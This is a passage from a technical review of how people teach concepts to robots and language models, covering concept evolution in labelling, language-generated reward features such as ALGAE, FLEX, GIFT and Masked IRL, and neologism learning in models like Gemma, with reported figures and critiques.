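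Averages like these can hide a change in the type of error. When the researchers asked a vision-language model directly whether a hard concept applied, its precision (the share of images it marked positive that were correct) was 0.53, and its recall (the share of true cases it found) was 0.90. The automatic labeller had a higher precision, 0.75, but a lower recall, 0.74. This would be a bad trade for a robot that handles glassware, because missing a fragile object does more harm than being too careful with a sturdy one.

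None of these methods can recover a distinction that the embeddings lack. One volunteer wanted to recognise only real stop signs in traffic, excluding drawings and posters. Toubal and colleagues found that the embeddings captured the general idea of a stop sign but did not easily separate real signs from pictures. More labels would help little in such a case, but better embeddings can help. When Stretcu and colleagues switched to a stronger pretrained model and kept the same procedure, the score rose from 0.68 to 0.76.

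The approach also works for concepts that have no name. *The Search for Squawk* (Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to animal recordings. An ecologist supplies a single example clip, the system finds similar clips for labelling, and a simple classifier is ready in under an hour. Ecologists used it to track fish sounds on a coral reef without knowing which species made them. *Revisiting Human-in-the-Loop Object Retrieval with Pre-Trained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses much the same method, combining fixed embeddings, a small classifier and actively chosen images.

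People can now describe a concept to a language model instead of labelling examples. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024) studied 37 non-programmers who built personal social media filters by labelling examples, writing rules and prompting a language model. Prompting produced the best filters, but participants preferred different methods in different situations and had trouble refining their filters with each method. Some ended up putting labelled examples into their prompts.

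### When the concept changes during labelling

Refinement is difficult partly because people are still working out what they mean. Someone sorting kitchen objects may call every steel tin sturdy until she comes to one that holds glass ornaments. If she then decides that contents count, her earlier labels no longer match her concept. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named this *concept evolution* in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*.

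Even experts can label inconsistently. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, reports that nine machine learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart, and their two labels for a page matched only 81.7% of the time. If their concept had stayed fixed and they had only made random mistakes, about 10% of the labels in each session would have been wrong, which is the most that the bootstrapping method tolerated well. But for six of the nine, significantly more labels changed in one direction than in the other, which suggests that their concept had changed. Averaging over more labels from the same person doesn't correct such a shift.

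Structured labelling makes it easy for people to change their minds. They can sort doubtful items into named groups, such as "lions" or "cat posters", rather than labelling each one "cat" or "not cat", and later move a whole group from one label to the other. The woman could keep a group called "tins with something inside" and decide about all of them once she has seen a few. In a controlled study, people with this tool revised their labels more often, labelled more consistently, and preferred it to ordinary labelling.

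*Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025) provokes the changes early. The system first proposes subtypes of the concept, with example images, and the user decides which ones belong. It then repeatedly shows her a few borderline images that raise the same issue, such as salads with creamy dressing for the concept "healthy food". A language model identifies borderline cases under the written definition, because a vision-language model's confidence poorly predicts what people find ambiguous. The user labels the images and can explain her decisions. The language model then drafts several revised definitions, and the system keeps the one that best reproduces all her labels so far. The final definition also serves as the classifier's prompt.

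Labels that users gave before changing their minds still count in that comparison, so they can pull the definition back towards a concept the users have abandoned. Teachers using such a system should correct old labels whenever they change a rule.

Nine people without experience in content moderation each spent about 45 minutes defining one concept with this system and another by hand, using image search and a written prompt. They then labelled 200 test images, so the test measured agreement with the concept as they understood it at the end. The first F1 score in each cell is for a model that received only the initial description, and the second is for the finished classifier:

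| Concept | With Agile Deliberation | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| "Paid to play" (clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards) | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.43 → 0.51 |
| Healthy food | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

The comparison for healthy food is weak evidence, because the people who worked by hand happened to have a more conventional idea of healthy food, which the model already matched well. With four or five people in each group, the difference for "paid to play" could also be due to chance. The evidence on effort is better, since everyone used both methods. Participants rated the effort needed for a good result at 3.1 with the system and 4.7 without it, and all of them preferred the system. When working by hand, they tended to search repeatedly for one kind of borderline case. One participant explained that "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions." An F1 score below 0.6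 after 45 minutes is still too low for a robot to rely on when it handles someone's glassware.

A concept can also change after the teaching is over, for example when a toddler joins the household and the family wants more things treated as fragile. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) points out that the images may not show such a change. The kitchen looks the same, so someone has to tell the system what changed and relabel a few examples.

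*Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes a way to limit that work. The system finds the stored examples that the new definition could affect, relabels those where the new rule gives a definite answer, and asks the person about only some of the rest. If the family decides that all ceramics now count as fragile, the system could relabel the plates and mugs itself and ask about a steel pan with a ceramic coating. This works only if the system has kept the old examples and enough information about each to apply the new rule.

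## Teaching in words that are turned into code

A family that decides to treat all ceramics as fragile can say so in one sentence. A language model can turn that sentence into a feature by writing a short program that takes the state and returns a number. Nobody has to guide the arm, as with feature traces, or label hundreds of cases, and anyone who can read code can check what the feature computes.

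### Finding the feature behind a demonstration

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, introduced ALGAE, a method that finds missing features by comparing two paths. It starts with a few demonstrations that the robot's current reward can't explain, and repeats four steps:

1. The robot plans the best path according to its current reward.
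2. A language model receives this path, the person's path, and a description of the task and the objects. It names the one feature that best explains why the person's path is better.
3. The model writes code to compute that feature, and the robot adds it to its list.
4. The robot refits the weights to the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning and plans again. If the new path is still too far from the demonstration, the cycle repeats.

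The comparison narrows the search for relevant features. If the coffee robot's path runs past the woman's face and the path she demonstrates goes around it, the model only has to identify the difference. Language models given only the task description proposed many irrelevant features, and each one gives the reward another way to fit the demonstrations for the wrong reason.

The researchers tested whether ALGAE could recover one missing feature for a simulated arm carrying coffee. They scored the resulting paths from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). When the arm had to reach a new goal and the missing feature was distance from a laptop, ALGAE scored 0.90, while the best alternative scored 0.63. ALGAE's lead was smaller when the missing feature was the tilt of the cup (0.73 against 0.58), although the prompt had mentioned that the cup was fragile and might slip.

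On distance from a person, the feature closest to personal space, ALGAE did no better than a language model that simply proposed features and weights. ALGAE scored 0.66 and the language model scored 0.67. Both scored 0.53 when the person was somewhere new. These figures contradict Peng and colleagues' claim that ALGAE did better on every feature.

They also tried three tasks on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, using three demonstrations for each. One task was to water a plant from the right height above the pot. ALGAE's lead was larger than in simulation because the room was cluttered and the language model working alone included the robot's position relative to every object.

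ALGAE's test for when to stop was unrealistic because it compared the two paths using the true features, which a robot in someone's home would not know. A person would instead have to watch the new path and say whether it was right.

### Adding, generalising and masking

ALGAE can only add features. After corrections about a laptop and a phone, a robot may have a feature for each but none that covers a tablet. ALGAE also keeps any feature that someone asked for by mistake. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* by Lee, Dennler and colleagues presents FLEX, a method that learns from typed corrections and can also widen or remove features.

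In one of the paper's tasks, a robot arm carries a bowling ball past a wineglass, a ceramic plate and a napkin. Suppose its only feature is distance to the napkin, left over from an earlier remark, and the person types "Keep away from the wineglass." FLEX then edits the list in three operations:

1. **Add.** The language model first checks whether the existing features are sufficient to explain the correction. If they are, it must answer that no new feature is needed. Here nothing covers the wineglass, so it proposes "distance to wineglass" and writes the code. The list is now *napkin, wineglass*.
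2. **Generalise.** The model states the likely reason for the correction, for example that a heavy ball could break the glass. It then checks whether any feature should refer to a broader property that matches this reason, choosing only from properties in the scene's description. "Distance to wineglass" becomes "distance to fragile objects", which also covers the plate. The list is now *napkin, fragile objects*.
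3. **Mask.** The model considers each feature separately and answers 1 if the robot needs it and 0 if not. The napkin gets a 0, which leaves only *fragile objects*.

The model has to generalise after adding a feature, because otherwise the new feature would cover only the wineglass. Masking works best on the finished list. If it came before generalising, the model might discard an older feature for the plate as irrelevant to a remark about the wineglass, although both belong under "fragile". The masking prompt also includes an instruction to consider whether a feature lumps several objects together when only one matters. The model may then catch a feature that has become too broad, but it can only delete that feature, and the robot would ignore the wineglass until the next correction.

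The correction changes only the features, and demonstrations still set the weights. If the person types "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX ignores what "even further" implies about the weight.

### How well the edits worked

Lee and colleagues first tested FLEX in a simple simulated grid, in seven scenarios that required different combinations of edits. In the kitchen version, the correction was "Don't burn yourself on the stove." They compared FLEX with ALGAE, with a method that lists every feature it can think of and then masks some, and with a single prompt that rewrites the whole list. The average scores, where 1 is best, were:

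| Edits required | FLEX | ALGAE | List and mask | Single rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers built the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, which probably gave it some advantage. The fairest comparison is with the single rewrite, which could have made any of the same edits. The single rewrite's scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, which suggests that the fixed sequence of narrow questions makes the language model more reliable.

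Each operation also ran alone 105 times. Adding produced the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, generalising in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. FLEX's high scores suggest that many of these errors either don't affect the path or are removed by a later operation.

A second test used sequences of five corrections in which the objects changed between stages. In the coffee version, the person wants to protect all electronic devices:

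1. Only a wooden bowl is present. The person mistakenly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl," so the robot adds a feature for it.
2. A laptop appears. After "Don't spill on my laptop," the robot adds a feature for that too.
3. The bowl is now beside the laptop and draws the coffee towards it. The person says to ignore the bowl, and the robot masks that feature.
4. A phone lies next to the laptop. The detour around the laptop also avoids the phone, so the person sees nothing to correct.
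5. The laptop is gone, and the robot carries the coffee over the phone. After another correction, it generalises from laptops to electronic devices.

At the fourth stage, the robot behaves correctly but its features are wrong. Someone could see this from a glance at the feature list, but not from watching the arm.

The researchers ran such sequences for the coffee, for the bowling ball, and for a lit candle near flammable objects. They tested the feature list from each stage on all five arrangements of objects. FLEX learned the right reward after one or two corrections and kept it. The other methods needed more corrections, and their results got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

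Twelve people, five of them new to robots, then typed the corrections themselves. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the list-and-mask method on different tasks, with five corrections per task. They watched the arm in simulation because some of the methods compared with FLEX moved it erratically. Participants rated FLEX significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance, understanding what they wanted, and not changing things they hadn't asked it to change. Between FLEX and list-and-mask, only the difference in understanding was clearly significant. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

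Afterwards, the researchers combined the participants' corrections with experts' demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward by the end of each sequence. However, as in the study of feature traces, the researchers chose what participants should teach. Participants could also replay the ideal path next to the robot's current one, so they never had to work out on their own what the robot was doing wrong.

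### Treating a new object like a familiar one

FLEX usually needs a correction before it widens a feature. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) instead leaves the features and reward unchanged and uses a language model to interpret new objects. The model compares a person's demonstrations with ordinary shortest paths and writes down the likely intent, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. When an unfamiliar object appears, the model either matches it to an object from the demonstrations that plays the same role under that intent, or labels it a distractor. If it finds a match, the robot applies its old reward as if the new object were the old one.

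A robot that learned to carry a bowling ball around a wineglass could treat a ceramic plate as another wineglass and ignore a napkin. An object either counts as a wineglass or doesn't, so the robot would give the plate exactly as much room as the glass.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often the reward picked the path a person would prefer. GIFT did 20% better than the next best method on packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and 7% better on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by similarity of description, or with a language model that was not given the intent. A toothbrush is closer to a paintbrush in appearance and description than modelling clay is, but the clay belongs in a bag of art supplies and the toothbrush does not. GIFT also matched objects correctly in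 two tasks on a real robot arm.

The results depend on how broadly the language model describes the intent. Someone who packs a paintbrush may be gathering art supplies or only painting supplies, and modelling clay belongs only to the first group. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model's level of abstraction can vary unpredictably and that GIFT doesn't yet abstain when it is uncertain. They prove that the error in the reward stays small if matched objects are similar enough under the intent. But the language model judges that similarity, so the proof doesn't guarantee a small error when the model matches the wrong objects.

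### Using words to tell a network what to ignore

*Masked IRL*, the source of the 19-number mug handover, uses language without writing any feature code. Hwang and colleagues train a network that computes the reward from the full state and the person's instruction. For each instruction, a language model marks which of the numbers matter. With "Stay away from the laptop", these are the positions of the gripper and the laptop. Training then minimises

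L = L_IRL + λ Σ_s Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

L_IRL is the usual loss for fitting demonstrations, and λ again balances the two parts. The mask mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with random noise added only to number j. If adding noise to an irrelevant number shifts the reward by 0.3, the sum grows by 0.3, so the network learns to ignore that number.

Setting the irrelevant numbers to zero would be simpler, but a mistake in the mask would then delete information the network needs. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still outweigh a wrong mask. In simulation, the penalty worked better than zeroing when the language model supplied the masks. *Masked IRL* chose the better of two paths up to 15% more often than a network that received the instruction without a mask. That network needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well.

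People often leave out part of what they mean. To interpret "Stay away", a language model compares the person's demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person wants to avoid. In a test with six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right one 76.4% of the time. Guessing would have succeeded about 40% of the time, since the missing word was either the name of one of three objects or one of the two words "near" and "far".

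Clarifying an unclear instruction before generating the masks raised their precision from 0.53 to 0.71 but lowered their recall from 0.91 to 0.88. With a clear instruction, precision was 0.79 and recall was 1.00. For personal space, a fall in recall is more worrying than a fall in precision, because a mask that omits the woman's position trains the robot to disregard her. This is a reason to give the full instruction, "Stay away from my face."

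Two experts also gave 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm. The researchers measured how far each method's path fell short of the best available one. This shortfall was 44.8% smaller with the language model's masks than without masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. The masks are easy to read, but the reward is still a network that nobody can inspect line by line.

### What the language model and the scene must supply

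All these methods assume that the language model already has the concept. The person mentioned only a wineglass, so the fact that bowling balls break plates has to come from the model. This is a safe assumption for widely shared concepts, and models have improved since ALGAE and GIFT, which both used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

Lee and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both acknowledge that personal and counterintuitive preferences are harder to teach. Generalising such a preference correctly is probably harder than adding a feature for it. If a woman says "Nothing on my left", code can compute that feature as long as the state includes the direction she faces. But if she protects one wineglass because it was her grandmother's, the model will probably extend the rule to every fragile object, as if she were worried about breakage. She can reduce this risk by giving the reason along with the correction.

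The robot could also ask the person what they prefer. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), the language model can do this when its own estimate is uncertain. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a tidying robot that instead asks a language model for help. A small model learns where each user likes to put things, and the robot consults the language model only when the small one is uncertain, so a household's habits take priority over common sense. Asking when uncertain helps less with counterintuitive preferences, since the model may be confident in the ordinary interpretation.

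The other assumption is that the scene comes with descriptions that code can use. In FLEX's experiments, each object had a position and a list of properties, such as "rectangular", "metal" and "electronic" for the laptop. The generated code calls a function that finds all objects with a given property. A real kitchen has no such list, so some other system must recognise the objects and decide which are fragile. For the Spot tasks, Peng and colleagues used image segmentation and captioning to identify and locate objects, but a plate's name and position do not specify whether it is fragile.

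A vision-language model could add that property. *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2023) trained one on 39,600 crowdsourced and 417,000 automatic annotations of properties such as material and fragility, which improved its judgements and a robot's success rate. The model learned what people infer from an object's appearance, so it would still miss the glass ornaments inside a steel tin. Current models also answer inconsistently about such properties, so a robot that relied on them might class a tin as fragile one day and sturdy the next. When Zeng and colleagues showed models the same two clips in the opposite order, the models picked the same clip as before in only 32 to 49% of the comparisons about hidden properties.

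### Readable code can still be wrong

A feature such as "distance to fragile objects" is easier to check than a network trained on feature traces, and a person who finds a mistake can correct it in a sentence. But the name is only a summary of the code. FLEX's prompt for the robot arm includes an example feature for the language model to imitate. Applied to fragile objects, it computes

φ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ max(0, 0.4 − dᵢ(t))

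Here n is the number of fragile objects and dᵢ(t) is the gripper's horizontal distance from object i at time t. Despite its name, the feature measures closeness, and it is zero at distances beyond 0.4. It also ignores height, so lifting the ball well above a wineglass does not change its value.

Averaging over objects causes a more serious problem. Suppose the ball passes at a distance of 0.1 from a wineglass for five time steps. If the glass is the only fragile object, the feature is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5. With nine other fragile objects out of range, it falls to 0.15. If the weight is −1 and a detour lowers the reward by 0.5, the robot goes around the glass in the first case but not the second. Summing over objects instead of averaging would avoid this.

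When no object has the property "fragile", the same code runs without an error and returns zero everywhere, so the robot treats every object as safe. Testing that the code runs would not reveal this, and some systems test little else. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour. One system it describes, Code-as-Monitor, confirms that its generated checks run but not that they match what the task requires.

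Refitting the reward to demonstrations gives more protection, because a feature that is always zero cannot explain why the person steered around the glass. It does not help if the code is right in the demonstrations but wrong elsewhere, as with the nine plates.

Generalising to the wrong property can be just as hard to notice. In FLEX's example scene for the coffee task, the laptop and the phone are both "metal" and "electronic", while the bowl is wooden, so a feature for metal objects would give the same values as one for electronics. But it would also keep coffee away from a steel saucepan and let it pass over a plastic keyboard. A person would quickly spot "metal" in the feature list if the robot showed it to them and they knew to look.

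## Teaching a language model a new word

A language model can turn a concept into code only if someone can describe the concept at least roughly, and some concepts are easier to recognise than to describe. A family may agree on which objects need careful handling but be unable to say what a tin of glass ornaments and a jug with a loose handle have in common. If their robot plans its actions in language, they could instead add a new word to its language model's vocabulary and teach the word's meaning with examples.

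Hewitt and colleagues proposed teaching language models new words, which they called *neologisms*, in their position paper on human and machine concepts. People coin a word when a concept comes up often and takes too long to explain each time. The Dutch word *gezelligheid*, for example, takes a phrase to translate. A word also fits into sentences, so people can negate it, qualify it or combine it with other words. An unfamiliar word also reminds people that the model may have learned something different from the nearest human concept.

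### A new entry in the vocabulary

A language model first splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up and passes to the rest of the network. To add a word, researchers append one token to the list, copy its starting embedding from an unrelated existing word, and train only that embedding. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

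*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the forerunner of this method, *textual inversion*, for a model that generates images from text. Textual inversion learns a word for a particular object, such as someone's teapot, from three to five photographs. It adds noise to a photograph, has the frozen model estimate that noise given a caption such as "A photo of" followed by the new word, and adjusts the word's embedding to reduce the error. People can then use the word in other captions, such as one requesting an oil painting of the teapot. Written descriptions of up to 30 words missed details, such as the pattern on a teapot, that the learned word captured better.

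### The training loss

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) defines a concept for a language model through pairs of contrasting answers. Each training example has a request x that contains the new word, such as a question followed by "Give me a ~short answer.", a chosen answer y_c that shows the concept, and a rejected answer y_r that is typical of the model's normal behaviour.

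Let p be the probability the model gives an answer with the current embedding, and p₀ the probability before training. The changes in log-probability are

Δ_c = log p(y_c | x) − log p₀(y_c | x) and Δ_r = log p(y_r | x) − log p₀(y_r | x)

and the loss for one example is

L = −log σ(β(Δ_c − Δ_r)) − log σ(βΔ_c)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β sets how sharply the loss responds to a change. The first term falls when the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. The second falls when the chosen answer itself becomes more likely. (The paper prints a plus sign in the first term where it should subtract the original model's preference. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, give the correct sign.)

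The second term keeps training from lowering the loss by making both answers less likely, the rejected one more so. With β = 0.2, the loss starts at 1.39. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the loss falls to 0.44. If training instead lowers the chosen answer by 5 and the rejected one by 15, the chosen answer still gains 10 on the rejected one, but the loss rises to 1.44 because the chosen answer has become less likely.

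### How well the words worked

Hewitt, Tafjord and their co-authors taught seven words to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. The words stood for long answers, short answers, single-sentence answers, answers that overuse "like", flattery, refusals and wrong answers. For each word, a stronger model answered each of 700 questions three times, giving 2,100 training examples. They then measured, on 100 new questions, how far each word moved Gemma's answers from its normal ones toward the training answers. On a ten-point scale for flattery, for example, the normal answers scored 1.6 and the training answers 8.5, so a score of about 5 would be halfway.

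On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training answers. Six of the seven closed between 95 and 105%, but the word for long answers closed only 36%. Gemma's answers were normally 778 words long, the training answers were 1,512, and answers using the new word were about 1,040. A paragraph of plain English telling Gemma to be exhaustive closed only 39%, so the cause is probably a limit on how much Gemma tends to write, not a fault in the new word.

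Training on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones helped. When the researchers trained only on the chosen answers, the average fell to 70%, and the word for overusing "like" closed 30% of the gap instead of 103%.

Gemma also learned new words for five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for methods of steering language models. The concepts included mentioning islands and mentioning payments. The scores, from 0 to 2, combine how well an answer shows the concept, how fluent it is and whether it follows the instruction. The new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91, and on four of the five concepts they did about as well as a prompt that described the concept in English.

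An alternative that requires no training is to put examples in the prompt. With ten examples, Gemma closed 46% of the gap on five of the simple concepts, compared with 101% for the trained words. The larger models Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro closed 96% and 86% from examples alone. Training an embedding may therefore add little in a model that learns well from its prompt.

Most of these concepts did not need a new word, since the researchers produced the training answers by giving a model English instructions such as "Be as concise as possible". For the AxBench concepts, that model was Gemma itself. Park and colleagues compared trained words with such instructions in Mistral 7B, another small model, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers. The word trained to produce answers under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, and the instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suitable for young children, the word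 closed 69.2% and the instruction closed 85.7%. If someone can state a concept clearly, an instruction will usually work as well as a trained word.

The case for new words is stronger when nobody can state the concept. Hewitt and his co-authors trained a word for answers that Gemini, a stronger model, finds more probable than a reference answer. They trained it together with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers. Gemma met the Gemini criterion in 67% of its answers with the trained word, and in 28% with five examples in the prompt. For short answers, which are easy to recognise from examples, the prompt reached 92% and the trained word 74%. A household's idea of careful handling might be similarly hard to convey, but the family would have to supply the examples themselves, and 2,100 is far too many.

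### The word in other sentences

A model that has learned a word should respond to it correctly in more than one sentence. In training, the seven words appeared only in "Give me a … answer." Hewitt and colleagues also tested five of them in other wordings, negations and combinations. The words closed 101% of the gap in the training sentence, 75% in other phrasings and 52% when a request combined two of them.

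Training for about ten times as many steps, with 16 sentence patterns (six of them negated), raised the last two figures to 96% and 76%. In the negated examples, the chosen and rejected answers swapped places, so the embedding also had to work after "not". The score for negated requests, which is 100% minus the gap closed, rose from 76% to 89%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that completely ignored the new word after "not" would score 100%.

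Park and colleagues found a similar pattern with words trained in a single sentence. In an example they report, using "not" with their word for child-friendly answers made the answer more technical, and using the prefix "anti-" made it more technical still. But when they asked for an answer that was both short and child-friendly, the share of the gap closed for child-friendliness fell from 69.2% to 23.4%.

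### Asking the model what the word means

The new word works in ordinary sentences, so people can ask the model to define it. Hewitt and colleagues call the reply a *self-verbalisation*. Nothing in the training data describes the concept, so a correct reply would show that the model can put into words something it learned only from examples. When asked about the word for wrong answers, Gemma wrote that the responses that went with it showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

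Such replies can also be invented, so the researchers check them by *plug-in evaluation*. They replace the new word in a request with the model's description of it and measure whether the answers change in the same way. They obtained descriptions of two kinds. For synonyms, they asked Gemma for a list of single words. For longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each new word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash condense the replies into one instruction. The table gives the share of the gap that each closed:

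| Concept | Starting word | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | 36% | 39% | voluminous, 24% |
| Short answers | accurate | 105% | 110% | identical, 58% |
| Single sentence | accurate | 98% | 98% | statement, 86% |
| Overuse of "like" | single | 103% | 32% | single, 5% |
| Flattery | single | 103% | 100% | unparalleled, 33% |
| Refusal | single | 95% | 76% | nonfunctional, 44% |
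| Wrong answers | single | 103% | 127% | tiny, 24% |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The average of 83% for long descriptions probably overstates how well Gemma can describe its new words, because its replies often showed the behaviour as well as describing it. For instance, the replies about the "like" word were full of "like", and the researchers suspect that Gemini picked up on this. A reader could notice that repetition without relying on Gemma's description of the word.

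A description can also score highly in plug-in evaluation by capturing a proxy for the concept instead of the concept itself. The training answers for the word for "wrong" were supposed to contain factual errors or fatal flaws, but the description was an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters and to avoid complete sentences. It closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did, because a judge who scores answers for wrongness will also give gibberish a high score.

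Many of the synonyms seem to be left over from the starting word. For the "like" word, which started from the embedding of "single", Gemma generated "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". None of them closed more than 5% of the gap. For the short-answer word, which started from "accurate", the synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, provide further evidence that using, recognising and describing a concept are separate abilities. In pilot tests, they taught two small models new words only through requests of the form "Give me a … answer", then checked whether the models could use the words as names for the concepts. To pass, a model had to distinguish answers that showed the concept from answers that did not, and pick the same answer from a pair regardless of order. The models failed in 11 of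 12 combinations of model, concept and training loss. They passed when trained instead on questions about the concept, such as whether a given answer contained it.

After training that included such questions, three larger models recognised nearly all of their new words' concepts with at least 93% accuracy. One word stood for reckless advice about extreme sports. When asked 90 times to define it in one word, Qwen answered "imbalance" 24 times, "risky" four times and "careless" three times. Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied". OLMo's were "entity" and "object", which fit the starting word, "thing". These models could recognise a concept they could not define. The more familiar failure is the reverse, where a model can define a concept but not apply it. A bad definition of "fragile" is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned the concept, and a good definition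 is only slightly stronger evidence that it has.

### "Give me a lack answer"

One of Gemma's odder synonyms for its new word also shortened answers. Hewitt and colleagues had trained Gemma to give single-sentence answers in response to the word, and they asked it for ten synonyms. Gemma incorrectly replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "no", "lack", "absence", "void" and others. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer" in their usual request, Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new word, and its median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. A lack answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe contained little more than a list of ingredients and the word "Repeat".

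The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*, a word that produces the same behaviour in a machine as the new word but seems to people to be unrelated to it. Other nouns in the same place do not always shorten the answer. With "a record answer", the average was still 42.8 sentences. But "machine-only" may be too strong, because a person given this odd request might guess that the answer should lack something, and a short answer lacks most of what a long one contains.

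The case shows that plug-in evaluation can count two expressions as synonyms because they have the same effect in one sentence pattern. "Lack" and the trained word both shortened answers in that pattern, but they would hardly be interchangeable in "The soup has a lack of salt". Two speakers mean the same thing by a word only if they agree across its many uses, including when to apply it, what follows from it, and what its negation implies. A robot and a family who both call a wine glass "fragile" agree on one use, but they may still disagree about whether the glass can go under a pile of plates, or whether an empty egg box is fragile too.

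Gemini shortens its answers when it reads "lack", though nobody trained it to. The ordinary words in a teacher's instructions may likewise have side effects that nobody has looked for.

### Does training install a concept or select one?

When a new word works, the model may have acquired a new concept, or the word may activate a concept the model already had. The second explanation is more likely for most of the words so far, since Gemma already had concepts such as flattery.

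Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, trained new words on definitions alone. They took texts that define a concept, replaced each mention of its name with a new token, and adjusted the token's embedding until a frozen model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicted the texts as well as possible. One concept was *recasting*, in which a language teacher corrects a pupil by repeating the sentence in its correct form. When the instructions used the word "recasting", the model recast only 17% of the sentences that contained mistakes and explicitly corrected most of the others. It recast 62% with the new token and 94% with the full definitions in the prompt. Llama was therefore able to recast, but the English name did not reliably trigger the ability. The new token triggered it more often, but also led the model to "correct" 54% of the sentences that had no mistakes. With the full definitions, that figure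 was 90%.

To see what happens with an unfamiliar subject, Sastre and Rosá trained one word on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, a Montevideo landmark they had invented. They tried ten prompts with each word. With the Eiffel Tower word, the model gave the correct architect and location, wrote accurate summaries and completed analogies. With the Austral Tower word, it wrote about a large, culturally important tower in Montevideo but made up the builder, the height and the construction date. When a prompt led up to the tower's location, the model assigned a higher probability to Buenos Aires than to Montevideo.

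For the Eiffel Tower, training had apparently picked out something the model already knew, while for the Austral Tower it had combined general ideas such as "landmark" and "Uruguay". However, the missing details were facts about one object, and someone can have the concept of a tower without knowing its height. The training was also light, with three passes through each article. Earlier work had stored long texts word for word in a single embedding by training it on one text at a time, so lack of space in the embedding is not an obvious explanation for the missing details.

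In *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, Studdiford and Misra (2026) examined the internals of two vision-language models as they learned new nouns. They gave the models pictures of an imaginary creature, with one new word for a single creature and another for several. The captions were otherwise identical, so only the pictures showed which word was plural. After training on 15 pictures for each word, the models preferred the right verb form in new sentences ("The tiny wugs jump", not "jumps") more often than chance, though less often than with real nouns.

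During training, the singular word's embedding moved towards the embeddings of real singular nouns, and the plural word's moved towards those of real plurals. Before adding the words, the researchers had located the parts of the network that control verb agreement. Intervening on those parts changed the verb after the new nouns too. The models had connected the new words to a concept of number they already had, even though the evidence came from pictures instead of grammar.

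There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, treat a trained model as an ideal predictor that has learned many tasks and uses its input to work out which one it faces. If τ is a task and s is the input, then

P(τ | s) ∝ P(s | τ) · P(τ)

The input can make a known task almost certain. But if training gave a task a probability P(τ) of zero, no input can raise that probability, and teaching the model a task that needs new behaviour requires changing the network's weights.

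They demonstrated a related limit with small networks trained to predict coin flips, where every bias of the coin was equally likely. A learned input of six vectors adapted the network almost perfectly to a coin with a bias of 0.2. No learned input fully adapted it to a coin picked at random from two, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, because evidence about a coin narrows the prediction to a single bias rather than two distant ones. Training the weights did. The theory does not strictly limit learned inputs, though, since they need not correspond to any real text, and some even made untrained networks predict well.

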